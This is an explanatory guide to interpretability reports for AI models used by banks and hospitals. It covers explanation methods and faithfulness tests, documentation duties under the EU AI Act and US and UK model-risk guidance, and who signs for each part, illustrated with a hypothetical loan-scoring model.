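# Interpretability reports for AI systems: what to document about model explanations, and who answers for it

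## What is an interpretability report?

An interpretability report is a record of what an organisation claims to know about why its artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves as it does. The organisation also records how it established each claim, how far a reader can rely on it, and who approved the model on that basis. Banks, insurers and hospitals have reason to keep one because they now use models whose workings their own staff cannot follow.

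The difficulty comes from how these models are trained. In a linear regression, an older statistical technique, each input has a fixed weight, so anyone can see how changing the input changes the result. A deep neural network learns thousands of numerical settings (parameters) from data, and a large language model learns billions. These parameters interact in ways that no engineer planned. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution that serves central banks, published a paper on this problem, *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). It argues that a supervisor is unlikely to trust a model whose results nobody can understand. For high-impact models, it calls for documentation that shows how the firm has dealt with this problem, in enough detail for a supervisor to assess why the model made specific predictions.

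A hypothetical bank uses a model to score loan applications from 0 to 100 and refuses every application that scores below 50. The model's inputs include the applicant's debt and income. One applicant scores 30. The bank can easily tell that it refused the loan because the score was too low. Its interpretability report must also give the reasons to believe that debt or income produced the 30, and that the model treats other applicants the way the bank thinks it does.

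### A document assembled from several sources

No single law sets out what an interpretability report should contain. Organisations draw on regulation, supervisory guidance, published templates and research on whether explanations are accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidance documents from authorities in five countries on model risk management, which is how financial firms control harm from wrong or misused models. Only a couple of the documents mention explainability explicitly. The others cover it only implicitly, through provisions on governance, documentation and validation.

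Newer guidance does not combine the pieces into one document either. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that deals mainly with generative AI and AI agents. It lists testing, documentation and internal audit as separate items among sixteen (OCC, 2026).

In *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting format with six sections and twelve elements that every organisation should document. They wrote it partly because few regulations define a sufficient explanation, and most do not specify how to evaluate one or report the result. The format is voluntary, so two careful organisations can produce quite different reports on similar models, and a reader has to check what each report covers before comparing them.

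An interpretability report is easy to confuse with three other documents. The first is the model card, a short summary of what one model is for, how well it performs and where it should not be used. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes the model card as a "declarative" explanation, meaning that its content is fixed in advance and the reader cannot ask follow-up questions. A model card for the loan model could give its error rate and intended use without any evidence about why one applicant scores 30.

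A system card is the report a developer publishes when it releases an AI system, usually one built on a large language model. It covers capability and safety tests, and sometimes research on the model's inner workings. But the developer writes it without knowing how a particular bank or hospital will use the system, so it cannot replace that organisation's own record.

An explanation sent to a customer is even shorter. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in which an insurer tells a policyholder that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The example does not account for the remaining 10%. The policyholder cannot check these figures. The insurer should record in its interpretability report the method that produced them and the results of any tests of that method.

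### Interpretability and explainability

"Explainability" and "interpretability" have no agreed meanings, and two prominent public bodies have published opposite definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why the model recommended accepting an application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at the output.

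NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the institute's risk management framework, uses the two terms in the opposite way from the BIS paper. In the NIST chapter, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, or "how" it reached a decision, while interpretability concerns "why" it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. Ramachandram and colleagues use the terms as the BIS paper does. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may change.

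The two usages are not exactly reversed, because NIST's "why" includes the meaning of the output in context, which is more than the BIS paper asks of an explanation. A loan officer who learns that a score of 30 falls well inside the range for refusal knows more about what the output means, but not what produced it. Definitions also differ among regulators. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote US regulators who define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", and a British regulator that defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms.

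Suppose a vendor tells the bank that the loan model is "interpretable". Under the BIS paper's definition, the bank can expect its staff to be able to follow the calculation from application to score, but under NIST's it can expect only that they will be able to make sense of the score. A report should therefore define the term at the start. Better still, it should spell out each claim in full ("our analysts can trace how debt enters the score") so that readers don't have to rely on the label.

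### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is any statement, score, picture or diagram that tells a person why a model produced an output or how the model works. An inherently interpretable model serves as its own explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow directly. Examples include a short decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of if-then rules, and a generalised additive model, which works out a separate effect for each input and adds the effects up.

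A rule list or decision tree has to be short for people to understand it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the view that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes at once, so they could inspect a tree with four hundred branches and still not understand it.

For other models, the analyst needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Many such methods need no access to the model's interior. Phillips and colleagues point out that it is often enough to submit chosen inputs and collect the outputs. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it may describe the model incorrectly.

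Researchers disagree about whether simple models predict less well, which is the usual reason given for not using them everywhere. Phillips and colleagues report that some researchers see a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases an interpretable model loses no accuracy. Both sides can be right about different datasets, so the bank has reason to measure the difference on its own loans before it settles for a model that needs post hoc explanation.

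Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one of the model's outputs, such as the 30 it gave this applicant. A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as how heavily it weighs debt across all applications. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other, because debt may matter a great deal on average and hardly at all for an applicant who has none.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. The numbers depend on the comparison used. Suppose the bank compares the applicant, who scored 30, with a reference group of past applicants whose scores average 60. An attribution might assign minus 20 to debt and minus 10 to income, which together account for the 30-point difference. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averages each input's contribution over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

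A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. The bank might tell the applicant, "With an income one quarter higher, you would have scored 50 and received the loan." Ordinary readers can use such a sentence. It reveals little about the model, which suits companies with trade secrets but leaves most of the model's workings unexplained. One refusal may also have several true counterfactuals, and someone at the bank has to choose which to send.

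For images, the common form of explanation is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the regions that contributed most to the output. Ramachandram and colleagues describe a system that helps radiologists look for lung cancer in chest X-rays and marks the relevant regions pixel by pixel. Heatmaps don't show how the model used the information in the regions they mark.

Researchers who study neural networks from the inside look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that are said to produce a particular behaviour. In related work described by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the AI developer Anthropic used "attribution graphs" to trace part of the chain of steps between a prompt and a response in one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results of such work depend on the analyst's choice of method, metric, threshold and data. One complete set of these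 choices is called a specification.

A language model can also supply text about itself, such as a chain of thought, which is the intermediate text it writes before its answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this text does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion, even though it often reads like a person working through a problem.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

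An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, and its plausibility is how well it agrees with what a human expert would expect. A post hoc explanation of any kind can have one property without the other, and readers can judge only its plausibility from the explanation alone.

The attribution that gave minus 20 to debt could be wrong. The model might not use debt at all, and low income alone might have lowered the score to 30. Some explanation methods fit a simple approximation to the model's scores. If the bank's past applicants with low incomes also tended to have heavy debts, the approximation can attribute to debt an effect that comes from income. The loan officer would find the explanation convincing, because heavy debt is a good reason to refuse a loan. But if the applicant paid off the debt and applied again, the score would still be 30. An analyst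 could have found the error in a minute by lowering the debt figure in the original application, rerunning the model and seeing that the score didn't change.

Nobody in this story acted in bad faith, but deliberate deception is also possible. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) on how people can manipulate explanations of a black box model to mislead its users. Professional experience may offer less protection than one would hope. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research by Han and others (2023) in which laypeople based their trust on an explanation's faithfulness, while domain experts based theirs on how well it matched what they already knew. If that pattern holds in lending, the veteran loan officer is most likely to accept the explanation about debt.

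Faithfulness is also separate from whether the model's decision was right. Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy from explanation accuracy, and a model can reach the correct decision while its explanation misdescribes how. A short explanation can still be faithful, as long as it doesn't give the wrong cause. Their example is a tornado warning, which leaves out why forecasters issued it and is better for being short.

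Analysts have no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, so a report that describes an explanation as "accurate" has to name the test used. Another property is stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If one more euro of income changes the main reason given for a refusal from debt to income, the bank should hesitate to send either explanation to the applicant. Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

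### Who reads the report

Different people open the report with different questions. For the loan model they might be these:

| Reader | Question |
|---|---|
| Developers | Does the model use debt and income as we intended, or has it learned an error in our data? |
| Validators | Does the evidence support what the developers claim, and do we get the same result when we repeat the test? |
| Approving committee | Do we know enough about this model to let it decide on loans, and under what limits? |
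| Supervisors | Can the bank show that it understands and controls the model, and who answers for it? |
| Users, here the loan officers | Should I accept this 30 or look at the application again? |
| People affected, here the applicants | Why did the bank refuse me, and what could I change? |

Independent validation is a review of a model and its documentation by competent people who did not build the model and whose objections can delay its launch. If validators lack that power, their review only gives the bank advice.

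Global explanations mostly serve developers, validators and supervisors, while an applicant wants a local one. Auditors and supervisors need technical detail that would be useless to a policyholder. Phillips and colleagues observe that a detailed explanation can be accurate and still fail the audience it was written for. They also note the commercial risk that someone who collects enough explanations may be able to piece together a company's proprietary model.

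The bank will therefore write several explanations of the same refusal, at different lengths. They may leave out different details, but they must all name the same cause. If the validators' file attributes the 30 to income and the letter to the applicant attributes it to debt, at least one is wrong, and the bank needs to find out which before sending the letter.

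## What do regulators require to be on file?

The two main texts for the hypothetical bank's loan model are the European Union's AI Act and the guidance on model risk that US banking agencies issued in April 2026. The AI Act is binding law, but its documentation duties do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The US guidance is in effect now, but a bank can depart from it without breaking any rule. As of October 2026, therefore, neither text requires the bank to keep a file on how its model arrives at a score. Other laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the US rules on credit notices, already govern what lenders must tell the applicants they refuse.

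### Who the EU AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest documentation duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as judging whether an individual is creditworthy. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that must pass an outside assessment before sale. This second group includes many medical devices, and Annex I lists the relevant product laws. Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have separate duties and a separate code of practice.

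The provider is responsible for most of the paperwork. It is the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system professionally. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both provider and deployer.

The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks additions in green and deletions in red, which helps anyone whose policies cite the original text.

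The lawmakers' reasons, given in the preamble, are that technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. A harmonised standard is a specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start by assuming that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without standards, each provider has to work out for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means for its product. In July 2026 the lawmakers still described the standards as delayed and urged the Commission to have them and other guidance ready in time. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards don't exist by then.

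Many models already in use may never need the documentation. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank's model has been scoring applications since 2025, it could run for years after December 2027 without a technical file. The European Parliament and Council add that the date of the first unit counts for every later unit of the same type and model, so a vendor can keep selling an old design to new customers. They do not say in the preamble whether retraining a model on new data changes its design, which matters because a lender may retrain every year. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

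Once the duties apply, a provider that neglects them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is the lower of the two figures for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for somewhat larger companies, which the amendment calls small mid-caps.

### The technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The file must show that the system complies with the Act, clearly enough for national authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations with official authority to assess products) to check. Equality bodies and others that enforce fundamental rights can also obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. That could matter if someone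 suspects the bank's model of discrimination. Article 11 does not give the deployer or the applicant a right to see the file.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents in nine points, which the 2026 amendment did not change. Point 2(b) is the closest to a requirement to explain how a model works. The provider must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". It must also describe any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. The bank might write that its network estimates the probability of default from forty inputs, that the developers chose the network over a decision tree because it made fewer errors on past loans, and that they set the cut-off at 50 to keep expected losses below a certain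 level.

The phrase about parameters is awkward, because nobody can usefully state the relevance of each of the millions of parameters in a neural network. Elsewhere the Act uses "learnable parameters" for those numbers, which suggests that the drafters meant something broader here, probably the factors a system weighs, such as debt and income. On that reading, the bank must give the authorities a global explanation of its model. But point 2(b) requires only a description. A bank could submit a ranking of inputs produced by a post hoc method, and point 2(b) sets no test of whether the ranking is faithful to the model.

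Point 2(e) requires the provider to assess what human oversight the system needs, including the technical measures that would help deployers interpret its outputs. Point 3 requires the provider to describe the measures it actually put in place, along with the system's limitations, its accuracy for particular groups of people and the unintended outcomes the provider can foresee. An authority can find shortfalls by comparing the two, without examining the model. For example, the bank's assessment might conclude that loan officers need reasons with every score, while its description shows a screen with only the score.

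Point 2(g) is a less obvious basis for testing explanations. It covers the provider's test procedures and the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements in the same part of the Act. The responsible people must date and sign the test reports. The articles on interpreting outputs are in that part, so a provider that relies on an attribution tool to satisfy them has reason to report how it checked the tool. The provider could object that point 2(g) does not mention explanations, or it could submit a trial in which loan officers found the tool easy to follow. Such a trial would measure plausibility, and the wording does not clearly rule it out. A careful provider would still report a faithfulness test, because an authority can ask how a misleading tool helps anyone interpret an output.

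Under point 7, a provider must list the harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements. A provider that prepares its file before the standards appear therefore has to explain its own reasoning on what makes an output interpretable, and may have to revise it later.

SMEs and small mid-caps may supply the Annex IV elements in simplified form. The Commission must create a form for this purpose, which companies choosing the simplified route must use and notified bodies must accept. These companies remain subject to the same underlying requirements as large ones.

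### What the provider must tell the deployer

A hospital or bank that buys a high-risk system receives instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the amended Act's text on what these must contain. Several items in Article 13(3) concern explanation:

- where applicable, the system's technical capabilities and characteristics for providing information that is relevant to explaining its output, under point (b)(iv);
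- where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, under point (b)(vii);
- the human oversight measures, including technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret, under point (d);
- where relevant, the mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret the system's logs, under point (f).

Article 14 covers the staff who oversee the system. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 4(c) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets them correctly interpret its output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override that output. These requirements all apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

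The law thus requires information that helps people interpret outputs, not an account of the model's internals. Suppose a vendor tells the bank that about one in four past borrowers with scores near 30 defaulted, that the score is less reliable for self-employed people, and that an officer should review any application within five points of the cut-off. This information helps an officer interpret a score of 30 and use it sensibly, and the vendor can provide it without knowing how the network combines debt and income.

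No general rule obliges a provider to use an inherently interpretable model or to trace a network's circuits. One could argue for a stricter reading, because Article 13(1) requires a system's *operation* to be sufficiently transparent and point (b)(iv) mentions explaining the output. But Article 13(1) defines sufficient transparency as enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and it calls for an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency. The words "where applicable" in point (b)(iv) also leave room for a system with no explanation feature. An authority could still decide that a particular use is too risky without one, but it would have to argue from the needs of the people overseeing the system.

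Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be "correct", as well as concise, complete and clear. A vendor who writes that its tool displays the reasons for each score is making a factual claim, which is false if the tool attributes to debt an effect that comes from income. A deployer who doubts the tool therefore has grounds to ask for evidence for the claim. The vendor can avoid the problem by claiming less, for instance that the tool gives an approximate ranking of inputs.

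Many companies will build on another firm's AI system and need information that its instructions may not contain. A company that turns such a system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and must produce the technical file itself. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must help by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A supplier whose model or component goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. Free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless they are general-purpose models. A bank that wants to test explanations of a model it buys should settle its access in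 this agreement, because attribution methods need many runs of the model and research on circuits needs the model's internal values.

### Logs and retention periods

Explaining a single decision requires data from that decision. The AI Act covers this by requiring high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

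Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The provider of a loan model has to decide which events to log to serve the article's general purposes. Article 12 does not expressly require the provider to log the explanation that a loan officer saw, or the version of the method that produced it.

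Article 18 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Article 19, on the same site, requires providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides differently. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that EU financial services law already requires.

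If an applicant complains nine months after the bank refused the loan, the bank will still have its general description of the model, but it may have lawfully deleted the figures that produced the 30. Without them, no analyst can rerun the application or test the explanation the bank gave. Six months is only the minimum, however. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so a lender has a good argument for keeping logs at least as long as an applicant can bring a claim. Data protection law favors a shorter period, because the logs contain personal information about people the bank turned away. The bank has to choose a period and record its reasons.

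### Banks in the United States

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the supervisory letter on model risk that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC adopted it through Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and its handbook booklet on model risk. Many banks will have policies that cite one or more of the old documents.

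The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The loan model fits this definition, but a simple spreadsheet calculation or a fixed set of rules with no such theory behind it does not. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also matter to a smaller bank that relies on many or complex models. How much work a bank should put into a model depends on the model's inherent risk and its "materiality", which combines its purpose with the size of the business it affects. A bank may need to do little more with an immaterial model than identify it and watch for changes that would make it material.

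The documentation section of the new guidance is only two sentences long. It describes documentation as helping with continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and fixing faulty models, but doesn't list what the documentation should contain. The earlier guidance, SR 11-7, set a standard that a bank could apply. It called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. A bank that wants a working rule for its interpretability report could reasonably keep using that standard.

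SR 26-2 mentions interpretability in its passage on conceptual soundness. Conceptual soundness means, roughly, that a model's design makes sense for its task. Validators assess it by examining and documenting the main modelling choices, assumptions, judgements and data, as well as the developers' tests. The agencies write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, but that other assessments may be more practical for others, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

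That is the only mention of interpretability in the guidance, and it is sensible. A traditional credit model has a theory that a validator can criticise, for example that default becomes more likely as debt rises relative to income. A neural network with forty inputs may have no comparable theory, so a validator has to study its behaviour to judge whether it makes sense. The agencies do not define "interpretability measures" or explain how accurate one must be. They also offer benchmarking as an alternative, so a bank could compare its network's predictions with those of a simpler model and never produce an explanation. Benchmarking can show that two models agree on most applicants, but not that they agree for the same reasons, and it provides little information about the applicants on whom they differ.

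The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies cover vendor models in a separate section of their guidance. They recognise that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology as proprietary, but still treat validation as important, whether the bank's own staff or outsiders do it. They expect sound practice to include an understanding of the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. If the bank has customised the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. The guidance gives banks no right to the vendor's information, so a bank depends on its contract and on what it can learn by testing the model from outside.

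The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. An examiner therefore cannot fault the bank simply because its file lacks an interpretability measure. However, a footnote says supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from insufficient management of model risk. If the bank lends heavily based on a model that nobody there understands, and loses money, the missing measure could become evidence of an unsound practice. The guidance is best read as a description of what supervisors regard as good management, and a prudent bank will treat it as more than optional.

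Another footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) from the guidance because both are novel and changing rapidly. The principles do apply to other AI models, including the neural network that scores loans, but not to a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements or drafts the refusal letter. If the bank uses the language model to extract income from documents and then feeds the figure to the scoring network, the guidance covers the network and the quality of its inputs, but not the language model. The agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management and governance practices for excluded tools. For national banks, the OCC's separate framework for examiners gives some idea of what those practices might include.

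The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The request would only collect public comments, so it would create no new duty for banks, but it could eventually lead to guidance that does cover language models. Some US states also have laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, but those laws bind the developers and not the banks that use the models.

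### Medical devices and international guidance

The EU regime will cover AI in medical devices from August 2028 if the device's own product law requires an outside assessment. Article 11(2), in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, provides for a single set of technical documentation covering both the AI Act and the product law. Its required contents may still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it can limit particular duties in those areas, including those on documentation, instructions for use and human oversight. A manufacturer designing an explanation feature now therefore cannot be sure which law's wording it will have to satisfy.

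In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Manufacturers must by law support their applications with evidence, but FDA guidance, whether draft or final, consists of nonbinding recommendations. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles that treat transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic (how it reached a result) when that is available. For a deep network that reads X-rays, a reliable account of the logic may not exist. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA set out more fully what an application for an AI-enabled device should contain, including a description of the model and its development, and gave an example of a model card.

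A US statute gives explanation more weight for software that makes recommendations to doctors. Such software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so the maker of a system for finding lung cancer in chest X-rays cannot use it, even if the system produces good heatmaps to explain its results.

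Financial supervisors can also draw on a 2026 supervisory toolkit from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of securities regulators, and a set of sound practices dated October 2026 from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 economies. Neither body can impose duties on a firm, but their material will affect a bank or fund manager if its national supervisor uses it when writing rules or questioning firms.

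| Regime | Document | Main reader | Date and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, uses in Annex III such as credit scoring | Technical documentation under Article 11 and Annex IV, available for ten years | National authorities and notified bodies | 2 December 2027; binding |
| EU AI Act, uses in Annex III | Instructions for use under Article 13 | Deployers and the staff who oversee the system | 2 December 2027; binding |
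| EU AI Act, uses in Annex III | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Providers, deployers and authorities | 2 December 2027; binding |
| EU AI Act, regulated products such as medical devices | The same documents, with one technical file for both laws | Notified bodies, national authorities and deployers | 2 August 2028; binding, though the Commission may limit some duties |
| US banking, SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Model documentation and validation records; no prescribed contents | The bank's validators and auditors, and supervisors | 17 April 2026; not binding |
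| US medical devices | Application to the FDA, and information for users | FDA reviewers, clinicians and patients | In force; the application is binding, the transparency guidance is not |
| IOSCO toolkit and FSB sound practices | None required of firms | National financial supervisors | 2026; not binding |

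## Who is accountable for the report?

Neither the AI Act nor the US guidance names a person who must sign an interpretability report. The most useful official description of who does what is *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 and assigns duties to everyone from the developer to the board. It covers British banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It contains supervisory expectations, so a bank does not break the law merely by departing from one, though it should be ready to explain why.

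Suppose the bank is British and the principles cover it. The principles do not mention interpretability reports, so the bank has to use general duties to work out what each person signs for.

### From draft to signature

Responsibility for the report starts with the model owner, here the head of consumer lending. The PRA makes owners accountable for monitoring a model's performance, having it validated and giving validators all the information they need. The owner therefore signs a statement that the report covers the model version now scoring applications and that nobody has withheld an unfavourable result. An analyst can compile the file, but the owner is accountable if it leaves out a failed test.

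The developer runs SHAP on past applications and reports that debt is the main reason for low scores. The PRA expects a model's documentation to let an independent expert understand how the model operates and reproduce its results. If the bank holds the explanation to the same standard, the developer must record the whole specification, including the reference group and the software version. The developer signs for these choices, including any default SHAP settings they accepted, and for having reported any runs that gave a different answer.

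The validator signs a separate opinion. The PRA says validators should take no part in developing a model and have no stake in whether the bank approves it. Here the validator lowers the debt figure in 200 old applications, reruns the model and finds that 183 of the scores do not change. The validator reports this as a finding against the developer's explanation. An outside firm could have run the test, but the bank's validator would still have to judge whether it was the right test. The validator should not repair the explanation, because someone else would then have to validate the repair.

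The model risk committee, or an individual the bank appoints instead, decides whether the bank may use the model and on what terms. The PRA expects whoever approves a model to ensure that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations, so the committee remains accountable for that follow-up after it approves the model. It can tell the owner to fix the explanation, but it can't close the matter until someone shows that the fix worked.

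Once the model is in use, loan officers have duties too. The PRA holds users accountable for using the model only for its intended purpose and for taking its known limitations into account. They can do this only if the owner has told them about the finding on debt.

A senior executive, perhaps the chief risk officer, has overall responsibility for how the bank manages model risk, but does not certify that debt lowered any particular score. The PRA suggests duties that include ensuring independent validation, providing enough staff and systems, and acting promptly when model risk exceeds what the board has agreed to accept. If the validators had no time to test the explanation, the executive has to answer for that. Owners, developers and users remain responsible for their own models.

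The board approves the policy on model risk and sets the limits on model use and the tolerance for errors. The PRA expects directors to challenge the outputs of the bank's most material models and to understand what those models can and cannot do, but they don't need to read SHAP output. If this model decides most of the bank's consumer loans, the directors ought to know that the bank cannot yet say reliably why the model refuses people. They can ask the committee to investigate, but they still have to understand its findings.

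Internal audit does not sign the report. In the US guidance, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies write that auditors would generally not repeat development or validation work, but would evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies. An auditor might pull the loan model's file a year later and check whether the finding on debt changed anything. The PRA also wants auditors to verify independently that validators have the experience, standing and incentives to object.

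### Effective challenge

Supervisors call the validator's contribution "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defines as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and "effect appropriate changes". Validators need the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence to bring about changes. Read literally, this definition excludes validators whose objections never change anything, even if the objections are good.

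A bank can meet one of these requirements and miss another. A validator who knows credit risk well may not know that SHAP values depend on the reference group, and so may not ask about it. Another may know what to ask but have a reason not to, because their bonus depends on launching the model on time. A junior validator who reports to the head of lending can raise the right objection and be ignored.

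British and American supervisors differ on how much organisational structure matters. The Federal Reserve and its partners write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk function. The PRA expects banks that use their own models for capital calculations to show independence through separate reporting lines. The American position suits a small bank, where two competent modellers could review each other's work. A supervisor can check a separate reporting line in minutes, but it does not guarantee that reviewers ask good questions. To assess rigour, the supervisor needs evidence of what reviewers asked and what happened next.

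Minutes are the obvious place to keep that evidence. Neither authority prescribes what they should contain, so the following entries for the loan model are a recommendation:

- **Question:** The validator asked whether anyone had changed the debt figure and rerun the model.
- **Answer:** The developer had not. The claim about debt rested on SHAP alone.
- **Objection:** The validator reported that 183 of 200 scores did not move when debt fell, and said the bank should not give debt as a reason for refusal.
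- **Condition:** The bank may use the model, but may not cite debt in refusal letters. The owner will bring a corrected explanation, with new tests, by 1 March.
- **Dissent:** The head of compliance voted against, because loan officers would still see debt on their screens.

If a committee records only that "the explanation was discussed and approved", an auditor has nothing to check. A committee can also stage a discussion for the record, so an auditor gets better evidence by comparing the draft that the validator received with the version that the committee approved. If two years of files show no changes after validation, either the developers are unusually good or the validators have stopped looking hard for problems. Repeating a few of the old tests should help to show which.

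Some companies keep meeting minutes short because a regulator or a claimant might use them later. But the people who attended may need those minutes to show that they asked the right questions.

### What the committee's mandate should fix

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat their customers, collects examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the regulator found firms with no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI. Others had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, and when risks emerged, staff had no clear route for challenging a decision. One firm did better by setting up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for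 UK firms* (2026).

The PRA expects a bank's policies to set out the roles and responsibilities of whoever approves models, but leaves most of the detail to the bank. A mandate for the loan model's committee could look like this:

| Point | What the mandate could provide | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Members from lending, risk and compliance, and one person who understands explanation methods | The PRA expects appropriate skills and documented roles; this list is a recommendation |
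| Quorum | No vote without the validator's report and a majority of members from outside lending | Recommendation |
| Conflicts of interest | Members whose pay depends on the launch may speak but not vote | The Federal Reserve's guidance covers conflicting incentives; the bar on voting is a recommendation |
| Access to the model | The committee can order a test on the current version and see the result before it votes | Recommendation |
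| Power to stop deployment | The committee can refuse, restrict or suspend the model, and the chair can suspend it between meetings | The PRA expects processes for restricting or prohibiting use; the chair's power is a recommendation |

None of these points is binding, since even those from the PRA and the Federal Reserve are expectations or guidance. The quorum matters most when the bank is in a hurry, because the rest of the mandate offers little protection if three members from lending can approve a lending model by themselves.

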